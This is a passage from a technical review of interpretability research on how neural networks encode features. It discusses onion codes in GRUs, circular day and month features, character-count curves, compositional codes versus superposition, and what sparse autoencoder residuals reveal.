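Small recurrent networks provide a clear example of magnitude carrying meaning. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU processes one symbol at a time and keeps a single state vector, so by the end of the input this vector has to hold the whole sequence.

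The smallest networks appeared to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and to mark its position by magnitude. In a simplified example, the symbols a and b have orthogonal directions, and the scale is 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. The sequence "ab" is then a + 0.1b, "ba" is b + 0.1a, and "aa" is 1.1a. To read the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest component, subtracts it, and repeats this with the remainder. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network must peel off one layer to reach the next.

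They tested three accounts of how the networks stored sequences. In the first, each position has its own linear subspace. To test it, they learned a rotation of the state vector and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then swapped in the dimensions for some positions from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the expected mixture. In the second account, each pair of neighboring symbols has its own subspace. For the third, the onion account, they learned one vector per symbol and a set of scales for each position. They then replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new and old vectors at the scale for its position. The table shows how often each intervention worked.

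| Width of the state vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per neighboring pair | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion intervention also worked on the large networks, which had separate linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't establish an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention's adjustable scales could imitate the way those networks stored symbols. The evidence for an onion code comes from the smallest networks, where the onion intervention worked and both linear interventions failed. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the test of position subspaces replaced about half of the symbols at once and the test of pairs replaced only one, but this difference can't explain why the test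 of pairs also failed.

Two controls strengthen the result. Holding fixed the terms that determine how the scale changes with position reduced accuracy from 87% to 21% at a width of 64. The search for linear subspaces also succeeded on small networks that did not receive their own previous output as an input while repeating the sequence, and so could not remove the symbols they had already produced. The method could therefore find linear codes in networks of that size.

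Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one would have missed the onion code, because neither could decode the full sequence from the state vector. Only probes that removed the symbols one at a time succeeded.

It's unclear how common such codes are. They suit a memory that the network reads in order. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn them, but they point out that large language models are under similar pressure to fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

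### Circles for days and months

Some features need more than one dimension even if magnitude plays no special role. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for them in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible.

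A feature whose values lie on a circle can still be reducible. For example, if a network placed four equally common seasons at the corners of a square, axes parallel to the sides would split the feature into two independent coordinates with two values each. Days of the week placed at the corners of a regular heptagon can't be split this way.

Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. One is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The other measures how many points fit inside a narrow band around a single line, as they would if one part of the feature were often inactive. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century formed circles in GPT-2, and days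 and months also did in Mistral 7B. Ranked by the scores, the GPT-2 circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. They could not tell whether other high-scoring groups were features they had failed to interpret.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though it has both circles. So a model can contain a circle without being able to use it for this task.

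In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer toward the new starting day or month almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did. It usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components. The plane they had found with the SAE also worked, so the result does not depend on training a probe to look for a circle.

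These experiments show that the plane affects the answers, but they don't prove that the circle is a single feature. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle and concluded that Mistral reads the day from the angle. Seven ordinary features, one for each day, would give the same result if their directions were evenly spaced in the plane and the model output the day with the highest readout. Changing the distance from the center multiplies all seven readouts by the same amount, so which one is highest still depends only on the angle. As described earlier, Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months from features of this kind.

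Intermediate values are also ambiguous. In Mistral, the activation for "very late on Monday" was shifted toward Tuesday, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time or if the activation were a mixture of a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature. An equal mixture would be about 10% closer to the center than a point on the circle, or about 3% closer for neighboring months, and this difference would be hard to detect in noisy activations. Better evidence would come from a computation that uses the shape of the circle, such as a rotation that moves every day forward by two.

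### The curve for character counts

Gurnee and colleagues found a computation of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, the model has to compute how many characters are on the current line, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. If one direction encoded the count, the averages would lie on a straight line. This test applies the first section's idea of gradually raising one feature's value and following the activations.

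Averages over real text can also curve when the underlying features are linear. Suppose the count lies along one direction, but a separate feature for "near the end of a sentence" is more common at some counts than at others. The averages at those counts would bend toward the second feature. A curved average is therefore a reason to test whether and how the network uses the curve.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and whose next word was "aluminum". Within the six-dimensional subspace only, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

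The model also rotates the curve. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from them. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines. Before the comparison, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The weights of one head rotate these directions so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

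A representation along one direction could not support this comparison between a count and a width, because their product keeps growing as either increases instead of peaking where they nearly match. One direction would also need a very large range of magnitudes to keep 150 counts far enough apart. A curve can separate them while keeping the activation vectors at similar lengths.

This is stronger evidence for a curved code than the weekday experiments provide, because the model's weights use the relationship between the points on the curve. However, it comes from one task in one model, and the researchers knew which variable to follow. They acknowledge that the approach is much harder to apply to concepts without an obvious numerical scale.

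### Composition and superposition

A compositional code can make neurons look polysemantic even if each feature has its own neuron. Suppose a layer has six neurons, one each for red, blue, square, circle, large and small. A large red square and a large blue circle both activate the "large" neuron. A researcher who labeled the images only by color and shape might conclude that this neuron represents two unrelated things, red squares and blue circles.

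Researchers often call any code that spreads information over many neurons a distributed representation. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from Anthropic, that this term combines two ideas, composition and superposition. He writes that they differ in how they generalize and in which functions can be computed linearly.

A layer that represents only colors and shapes might use a compositional code, in which the activation for "red square" is the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". A linear readout that has learned to recognize red squares by their color will then also respond to red circles. If each combination instead has its own unrelated direction, learning to recognize red squares does not help the readout recognize red circles.

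But a code with a separate direction for each combination lets a linear readout compute more functions than a compositional code does. Suppose a readout should score red squares and blue circles high, and red circles and blue squares low. In the compositional code, an item's score is its color's contribution plus its shape's contribution. The scores of a red square and a blue circle therefore have the same total as those of a red circle and a blue square, so no linear readout can make the first two high and the other two low. If the four combinations have linearly independent directions, a readout can give each one any score. When there are many more combinations than dimensions, they have to be in superposition, and interference adds errors to these scores.

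### Testing for reusable parts

One test for a compositional code is to predict the activation for a combination that was left out of the analysis. If activations are sums of parts, then

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle.

The prediction is perfect if the code is exactly compositional. If the four combinations instead have orthogonal directions, the predicted vector is orthogonal to the correct one. A researcher can test a probe in the same way, by training it to detect red on some shapes and testing it on others.

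Success on combinations that are new to the analysis is better evidence that the network can reuse the parts if those combinations also never occurred in its training data. A network that has seen every combination may have built separate features for familiar ones, such as "stop sign", as well as features for their parts. However, few people know exactly what a large language model's training data contained.

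Another test measures how much of the variation between items comes from their parts. Suppose there are ten colors and ten shapes, and we average the activations for each of the 100 combinations. In a compositional code, the color and shape averages account for all the variance between combinations, and this variance spans at most 18 dimensions. If each combination instead has an unrelated random direction, the color and shape averages account for only about 18% of the variance, by chance, and the rest is specific to the combinations.

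The share of variance is more useful than the number of dimensions, because a narrow layer can force any code into a few dimensions. A result between 18% and 100% is hard to interpret. The network may represent both parts and whole items, or the directions for the red items may be similar because the items are related. Layer normalization can also rescale combinations by different amounts, which would add some combination-specific variance to a purely compositional code.

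Gurnee and colleagues describe a two-part code near the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of directions represents the number of characters left on the line, and an almost orthogonal group represents the length of the next token. Adding a vector from each group gives a point for every combination of the two numbers, and a flat boundary separates the combinations that fit on the line from those that do not. On real text, this boundary gave an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen position without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Because the researchers formed the combinations by adding average vectors, the result shows that an additive code is useful here but does not measure how much combination-specific variation it leaves out.

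### Swapping one part at a time

If a representation is made of parts, a researcher should be able to replace one part without changing the others. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the activation for a red square should make the network behave as if it had seen a blue square. The test has to check both that the color changed and that the shape did not. It should also use several shapes, because a replacement that works on only one shape may have changed a feature that represents the whole item.

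The larger GRUs passed a demanding version of this test, in which Csordás and colleagues swapped the subspaces for several positions at once. The networks with at least 128 dimensions also repeated new sequences perfectly after training on only one million sequences, though there are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine symbols.

The same method shows that the parts may differ from those a researcher expects. At a width of 256, swapping individual positions usually failed, while swapping pairs of neighboring symbols nearly always worked. A researcher who tried only individual positions might have concluded that the code was not compositional.

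A sum of parts also doesn't record which parts belong together. An image with a red square and a blue circle gives the same sum as one with a red circle and a blue square. To distinguish them, the network could use a separate subspace for each object, as the larger GRUs do for positions, or add features for whole items.

A network could also attach the same arbitrary label, or ID vector, to every part of an object. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that such vectors can encode information by reference instead of by value, so they may have no meaning in terms of the network's inputs or outputs. A neuron that tracks "object 1" might respond to a red square in one image and a blue circle in another. It would look polysemantic, and a search for a shared visual property would find nothing. Swapping the labels on two objects could reveal the neuron's role, because this would change which label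 goes with which object without changing the colors or shapes.

### Where the categories overlap

A layer can use both a nonlinear code and superposition, so evidence for the first is not evidence against the second. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many sparse features, some with more than one dimension, in subspaces that are almost but not exactly orthogonal. A circle of weekdays would then have its own plane, but that plane could overlap with the directions or planes of other features. They describe their evidence for this as preliminary. In discussing ablation, Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that a subspace found for one set of features may also contain many others. They considered this less of a problem for the character-count subspace, because the model uses it on most tokens, leaving less opportunity for other features to share it.

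The character-count curve can be described either way. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse latents that each respond to a range of counts, with about two active at a time. Treating the latents as features gives ten overlapping features in six dimensions, which resembles the strong case of superposition, while treating the count as the feature gives one variable on a curve. Under both descriptions, similarity is positive between nearby counts, negative between more distant ones, and positive again beyond those. They show that this pattern arises whenever many points on a curve have to fit into a few dimensions, and they call it interference when they treat the latents as features.

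Compositional codes can also involve superposition. A layer with 500 dimensions may represent each item as a combination of one of 1,000 colors and one of 1,000 shapes, but it would still have to store the colors and shapes along overlapping directions. Passing the tests for composition would then explain why items with a common part share neurons, but the overlap between unrelated parts would remain unexplained.

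The onion code is especially hard to classify. It is compositional, because the small GRUs can repeat sequences they have never seen. It is nonlinear if the feature is "the symbol in position 2", since no fixed direction represents that value. But if we instead define a separate on–off feature for each of the 30 symbols in each of the nine positions, the idealized code is a sum of 270 feature directions in as few as 48 dimensions, where the same symbol in different positions shares a direction but has a different length. A decoder that peels off the layers can recover these features, so the code would also qualify as superposition if the definition allowed such a decoder and the recovery were accurate enough. It would not qualify if the definition allowed only linear decoders, or linear decoders followed by a ReLU.

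## Analysing what a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

If a layer does not encode its features as sparse sums of fixed directions, an SAE should reconstruct its activations with errors. The activation minus the reconstruction is called the SAE residual, or dark matter, and it can be large even for very big SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports only that its three SAEs, the largest with 34 million latents, explain at least 65% of the variance.

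The residual's contents, and how the residual changes as the dictionary grows, are more useful evidence than its size. Size alone is not very informative, because an SAE can also miss ordinary features.

### How the residual should shrink

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how the unexplained error should shrink as an SAE gains latents if the features are sparse and linear. In the simplest version of their model, every feature is either on or off, and one latent can represent it. The best SAE with N latents then learns the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the unexplained error is roughly proportional to N^−α. With α = 0.5, doubling the number of latents removes about 29% of the remaining error, and multiplying it by 100 removes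 90%.

Strong superposition predicts this steady decline. A rotated orthogonal code with sparse features has at most m directions, and an SAE needs at most two latents for each, one for positive values and one for negative. The SAE's residual should therefore be close to zero once it has 2m latents, as long as it can use enough of them at once. The same is true of incidental polysemanticity.

For curved features, the decline in unexplained error is harder to predict, because additional latents can keep covering the curve in smaller pieces. The error from dense structure, meaning anything active on a large share of inputs, should shrink very slowly, because a sparse autoencoder allows only a few latents to be active on each input.

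### Splitting the residual in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues tested how much of the residual, e, a linear map can predict from the activation vector, h. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B and a constant vector c to make Bh + c as close as possible to e. They call the predictable part, Bh + c, linear error and the remainder, e − (Bh + c), nonlinear error.

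The experiments used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text. The map was fitted on 150,000 of these vectors and tested on the rest. The R² for the residual vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, and was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents per input.

This R² is an average over the coordinates of the residual, and Shi and colleagues point out that it can differ from the share of the residual's total variance that the map predicts. Suppose nine coordinates each have a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.5, while a tenth has a variance of 91 and an R² of 0.05. The average R² is about 0.46, but the map predicts only 9% of the total variance. This matters in practice because the residual streams of some transformers have a few very large coordinates.

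SAE reconstructions also tend to be shorter than the original activation vectors, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs. A linear map could predict the resulting error by returning a fraction of the activation vector. If the map did only this, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, so shrinkage explains at most part of how well a linear map predicts the error.

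Engels and colleagues then measured the remainder as a fraction of the variance of the original activations. In one middle layer of each Gemma model, this fraction stayed nearly constant as the number of latents increased, when comparing SAEs with about the same number of active latents per input. Nearly all of the improvement came from shrinking the predictable part. In other layers the remainder fell somewhat as the SAEs grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

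They propose that the predictable part consists mostly of features the SAE has not learned, together with dense structure, and that the rest is mostly error introduced by the SAE itself. If so, "nonlinear error" does not refer to nonlinear features of the network.

### What a linear map can predict

The proposal is easiest to understand when features are orthogonal. If an SAE has learned every feature except the third, the residual is f₃w₃. Since w₃·h equals f₃, a linear map can compute the residual exactly by projecting the activation onto w₃.

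The table gives the R² of the best linear prediction in this case and four others. In the third row, the missing features have directions spread evenly over the same dimensions as the learned ones, and the learned features account for 70% of the variance. The fourth row has a single feature with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a latent that ignores values below 0.5. In the last row, the activations are spread evenly around a circle, and the SAE covers it with eight latents, one active at a time.

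| Source of the residual | R² of the best linear prediction |
|---|---|
| Missing features, orthogonal to the learned ones | 1 |
| Dense noise in dimensions of its own | 1 |
| Missing features that share dimensions with the learned ones | 0.30 |
| A latent that ignores small values of its feature | 0.20 |
| A circle covered by eight latents | 0.05 |

The split does not separate the network's linear features from its nonlinear ones. A curved feature ends up mostly in the remainder, but so do small values of a linear feature and missing linear features that overlap with learned ones. Dense noise, which is not a set of sparse features, can end up entirely in the predictable part.

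The third row is the biggest problem for a test of superposition, because features in superposition are expected to overlap. If the learned features account for a share s of the variance, and all the features are independent and evenly spread, the best prediction of the residual is (1 − s)h. Its R² is 1 − s, and the unpredicted part of the residual has s(1 − s) of the original variance. This fraction is zero when the SAE has learned nothing or everything, and largest when s = 1/2.

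Engels and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a control experiment. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving out some of the directions. The setup had no noise or encoder error, so their account predicts no remainder, but the unexplained variance was greatest in the middle of the range. They suggest that random directions are a poor model of language model activations.

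The method worked better on artificial activations built from a real SAE's reconstructions. The estimate of dense structure correlated with the noise added to the activations (0.98), and the estimate of introduced error correlated with the noise added to the SAE's output (0.90). The two estimates were largely independent of each other. The method therefore works on sums of learned latents, but it is unknown whether the features the SAE missed are arranged in the same way.

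The real measurements do not fit the evenly spread model closely either. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE with about 16,000 latents left roughly 31% of the variance unexplained, according to a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted. The evenly spread model predicts an R² of 0.31 for that residual, but the two parts were about equal in size. Some of the missing structure must lie in dimensions that the learned features use less.

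*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text had smaller residuals than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and that linear maps predicted less of those residuals. This fits the idea that the specialized SAEs had learned features that the general ones missed. It also means that the split between the linearly predictable and unpredictable parts of the residual depends on the SAE's training data as well as the network.

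### How the two parts differ

To test whether the distinction is meaningful, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the residual from the 16,000-latent SAE. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the remainder left 59%. Latents from the predictable part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test.

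These differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the remainder, which is a lot if the remainder contains almost no sparse features. Training another SAE on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the remainder would show how much of that 41% comes from a large dictionary fitting noise.

Engels and colleagues also added each part back to the SAE's reconstruction and inserted the result into the model. Each part reduced the harm to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the predictable part may have had a slightly larger effect. The remainder therefore also matters to the model's predictions. The earlier discussion of perturbations covers the separate question of whether SAE errors are unusually harmful.

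The encoder is a plausible source of introduced error because it has to choose the active latents and their values in a single step, even when the latents' directions overlap. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that builds the reconstruction one latent at a time, keeping the same dictionary and number of active latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the remainder.

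A weak encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the remainder, at least if gradient pursuit is a much better encoder than the SAE's own. The dictionary may still contain inaccurate directions, or the limit of about 60 active latents may be too low, and no encoder could fix either problem.

Outputs of SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model predicted another 4 to 14% of the remainder. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but this is less impressive because the reconstruction is the activation minus the residual, so it already contains the remainder with its sign reversed.

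### Predicting the length of the residual

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the squared length of the residual from the activation vector. This worked much better than predicting the residual itself, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. They give this range for all layers but also describe low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few.

A linear map can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of orthogonal features that are each either off or on at a fixed value. Suppose there are two such features, with values of 2 and 3 when on. The squared length is 4 if only the first is on, 9 if only the second is on, and 13 if both are. A probe that adds 2 times the first coordinate and 3 times the second gives the same results. In general, the probe is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's usual value.

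Engels and colleagues therefore use the score to test for sparse linear features. The squared length of the whole activation vector was almost perfectly predictable, which they consider favourable to the linear representation hypothesis. The length of the remainder was notably less predictable than that of the linear part, which they take to suggest that the remainder contains fewer unlearned features.

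The test relies on several conditions besides linearity. If a feature is +1 or −1 when active, its squared length is 1 in both cases, but any linear probe gives opposite answers, so the R² is zero even for a single feature with its own dimension. Features that stay positive but vary in strength are less of a problem. The R² is about 0.94 for a feature with values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Overlap is a more serious problem. If two features with directions of length one both have the value 1, the squared length of their sum is 2 plus twice their overlap, and a linear probe cannot account for the extra term. In the pentagon from the first section, with all five features equally common and independent, the R² is exactly zero, because a successful probe would need a positive output for all five directions, but the directions add up to zero.

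Engels and colleagues argue that the test should still work if the directions are nearly orthogonal and few features are active together. However, the probe is a sum over all the features, so its reading for any one of them includes interference from every other direction, active or not, and these small overlaps add up. With random directions and equally common on–off features in a wide layer, the expected R² is about m/d. With 32 features per dimension, that is only 3%, even though individual pairs of directions hardly overlap.

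The high scores in real models therefore need some further explanation. A few common features could account for most of the variation in length, or the directions could share a component. Engels and colleagues checked their explanation on the reconstructions of an SAE with 131,000 latents and found that the learned probe did resemble the weighted sum of latent directions. But a high score can also arise without any features. If μ is the average activation vector,

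‖h‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·(h − μ) + ‖h − μ‖².

The middle term is a linear function of h. For Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction and a mean whose squared length is five times the total variance, this term alone gives an R² of 0.91. Comparing the real activations with Gaussian vectors that have the same mean and covariance would show how much of the near-perfect score comes from this effect.

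### The error floor

If dense structure remains after an SAE has learned the sparse features, the error should level off as the number of latents grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found signs of this in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of latents, but the fit improved substantially when they added a constant to the formula, which estimates the level where the error stops falling.

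"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used TopK SAEs with k active latents per input. In its formula for GPT-4, the floor, meaning the error that would remain however many latents were added, is about 20% of the variance when k is 32 and 18% when k is 128. For 16 million latents and k = 32, the formula gives a total error of about 30%, so a third of the error is above the floor. Halving that third would take about 70 times as many latents. The fitted floor is therefore well below any error that the SAEs had reached.

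For the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted

fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317.

This floor is higher than the near-constant remainder, so they conclude that some linearly predictable error would persist even in an enormous SAE. That conclusion requires extrapolating both trends far beyond the measured SAE sizes. They attribute the persistent error to dense structure.

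In principle, the error should have no floor, because an SAE with enough latents could place a direction close to every possible activation vector and use only one latent at a time. Gao and colleagues make this point and note that such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the network. The estimated floor is more likely a component of the error that shrinks too slowly for the trend to be visible.

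To see how slowly the error could fall as latents are added, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The error fell with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 Small activations of similar width. At these rates, a thousand times as many latents would reduce the error by 83% for GPT-2 Small but only 24% for the noise, so a noise component that accounts for 20% of the variance would still account for 15%. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain a range of components, from highly structured to completely unstructured.

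The Gaussian control shows that real activations have structure that SAEs can exploit, but that structure need not be superposition. The control also supports only one possible explanation of the floor, because several power laws combined, for example from many features with different distributions, could produce the same bend over a limited range.

A floor does not show whether features overlap, either. Suppose a layer has 768 orthogonal features that are always active and have independent Gaussian values. Two latents per feature are enough to represent every value, but if only the 32 strongest latents can be active, the SAE leaves about 75% of the variance unexplained. The layer has no superposition, yet its residual will shrink as slowly as the Gaussian control's.

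The reverse case is the pentagon with one feature active at a time. The total squared overlap between its directions is at its minimum, 7.5, but an SAE with five latents and suitable thresholds can rebuild every activation perfectly. The lower bound on overlap, d(d − m)/m, limits how well a linear decoder can separate feature values, whereas an SAE uses a nonlinear encoder and only has to rebuild the activation vector. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that the bound does not imply that an SAE floor exists, or that such a floor should depend on the number of features per dimension.

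### Dense latents

The latents that SAEs learn provide direct evidence of dense structure. Some are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, far more than expected for a sparse feature. These latents could be artifacts of training, or they could represent something that is active that often.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs learn dense latents regardless of the data. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so dense latents depend on the data. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

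Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, as expected for features with both positive and negative values. Gao and colleagues had also seen such pairs, but suspected a failure of optimization in which one latent cancels mistaken activations of the other. The retraining experiment is evidence that the underlying signal is real, but it does not show that both latents in every pair are meaningful.

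Sun and colleagues linked some dense latents to plausible functions. Several tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to the model's predictions at every token. Others related to parts of speech or to the first letter of the next word. One pair correlated closely with how uncertain the model was about the next token. Removing the pair's direction reduced that uncertainty, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the model's final rescaling step fixed.

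These are linear features that happen not to be sparse, which makes them poor candidates for superposition.

Dense features may also contribute to the residual even when an SAE has latents for them. In GPT-2 Small, the two densest latents that Gao and colleagues found tracked position in the text, and TopK seemed to keep both from being active as often as necessary. An SAE that represents such a feature only when it is strong makes the error in the fourth row of the table above, and a linear map cannot predict most of that error. Some of the "nonlinear" remainder could therefore come from linear features that are active too often for the SAE to represent fully.

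### Curved features and wasted latents

Curved features can also slow the decline of the residual by taking latents away from other features. When Michaud and colleagues gave an SAE more latents to represent a circle, it divided the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own latent, and its training loss kept falling slightly. If a curved feature is common enough, dividing it further can reduce the loss more than learning a rare new feature would.

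They assume the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is small, a feature can absorb many latents while its loss falls only slowly. If β is greater than α, the exponent for feature frequencies, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller than α, an ever larger share of the latents goes to features the SAE has already found. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only about fivefold.

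A single curved feature can make an SAE's latents far outnumber the features it finds. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were on–off. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so counting latents as features would have overestimated the number found more than thirtyfold.

It isn't clear whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows α or β for real networks. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two public SAEs by how often they were active and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They say this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. But their formula makes the exponent −(1 + α), so the measured exponents would make α negative, which would favor the harmless case. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable guide to feature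 frequencies if some latents are covering curves.

To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial curved features. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave values of about 0.05, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents to represent them. When the distance from the center also varied, as it would if a feature could be stronger or weaker, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, because the SAE then represented the whole subspace with positive and negative axes. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and the best argument that SAEs do not waste many latents on curved features.

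They also looked for signs of crowding in real SAEs, since latents that cover one small curve should have very similar directions. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had an extremely close neighbor. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbor at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbors were dead. Close neighbors were more common in an SAE for InceptionV1, where they could be pieces of a curve or duplicates of one latent.

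The residual would shrink in a larger SAE under either superposition or curved features, so it helps to compare the added latents with those in the smaller SAE. If the added latents are mostly near existing ones, the improvement may come from covering known features more finely. Latents that point in new directions and respond to inputs the smaller SAE reconstructed badly would be evidence for new features.

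### When the residual is small

Even a residual of zero would not show that the latents match the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can explain most of the variance in artificial activations while recovering almost none of the true directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that perfect reconstruction can still leave the directions undetermined, even when the activations contain only one feature.

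Suppose all the activations lie along a single direction, v. An SAE can represent them with one latent along v and one along −v. It can also use two latents whose directions are each 80 degrees from v, on opposite sides. If both are equally active, their sideways components cancel and only the component along v remains. Since there are many possible sideways directions, a second SAE could use a pair with completely different ones. The latents of the two SAEs would then have cosine similarities of only 0.03, even though neither SAE would leave a residual.

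Ablating these latents would also be misleading. To reconstruct an activation of length 1, each latent must have an activation of about 2.9. Removing both leaves a squared error of 1, because none of the activation is reconstructed. Removing only one leaves a squared error of about 8.3, because nothing cancels the other's sideways component. A penalty on the total size of the latents' activations would discourage this solution, since the pair's activations total about 5.8, compared with 1 for a single latent along v, but TopK SAEs have no such penalty.

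## Changing width, sparsity or task during training

The tests so far apply to trained networks. To find out why neurons mix features, a researcher can change a suspected cause, train the network again, and check whether the mixing changes. If a shortage of dimensions causes the mixing, widening the layer should reduce it. Making the features less sparse should also reduce it, because interference then raises the loss more. If the mixing is an accident of training, it should depend more on the starting weights, the noise and the regularization (penalties added to the loss during training).

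Small networks show that these predictions are too simple, because the same change can affect both kinds of mixing.

### What toy models predict

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on two features with only one dimension to store them in. They varied the second feature's importance, meaning the weight of its errors in the loss, from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first. They also varied how often the features were active, from every input down to 1% of inputs. A network could store one feature and drop the other, or store both with opposite signs. The solution changed abruptly as importance and frequency varied, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

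A simple calculation shows roughly where the switch should happen. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, and its values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the less important feature have importance I, where the other has importance 1. If the network drops the less important feature and always outputs its average value, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores both features with opposite signs, it makes errors only when both are active, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing gives the lower loss when

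p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share a single dimension if each is active on less than 57% of inputs. If one is a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 16%. Above the threshold, superposition ends because the network drops a feature, so a test that makes features denser should also count the features the network still represents.

Scherlis and colleagues explain these outcomes in terms of capacity, which is the feature dimensionality discussed earlier. A network with limited capacity minimizes its loss by giving capacity to the features for which a little more would reduce the loss most. Features share dimensions when additional capacity has diminishing returns, but if the returns increase, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

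They worked this out exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of the squares of its input features. In this model, the returns diminish only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Suppose there are six features and three neurons, where five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. If the features have a kurtosis of 20, as in the earlier rotation example, their formulas imply that the network drops the sixth feature if V is below about 0.16 and gives it a full dimension if V is above about 2.2. Between these values, the sixth feature shares dimensions with other features. At a kurtosis of 3, this range shrinks to the point V = 1.

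The model also predicts that overlap disappears once there are as many neurons as features. With six equally important features, each gets half a dimension when there are three neurons, five sixths when there are five, and a full dimension when there are six.

But the neurons in this model could still be polysemantic. The network adds up the squares of its neurons' inputs, and this sum stays the same if the neuron axes rotate. Widening the layer could therefore replace superposition with a rotated orthogonal code. A researcher who counted only polysemantic neurons might see no improvement, even though the features no longer overlapped.

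### Features that share a neuron by chance

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report, Lecomte and colleagues explain how features can end up sharing neurons even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

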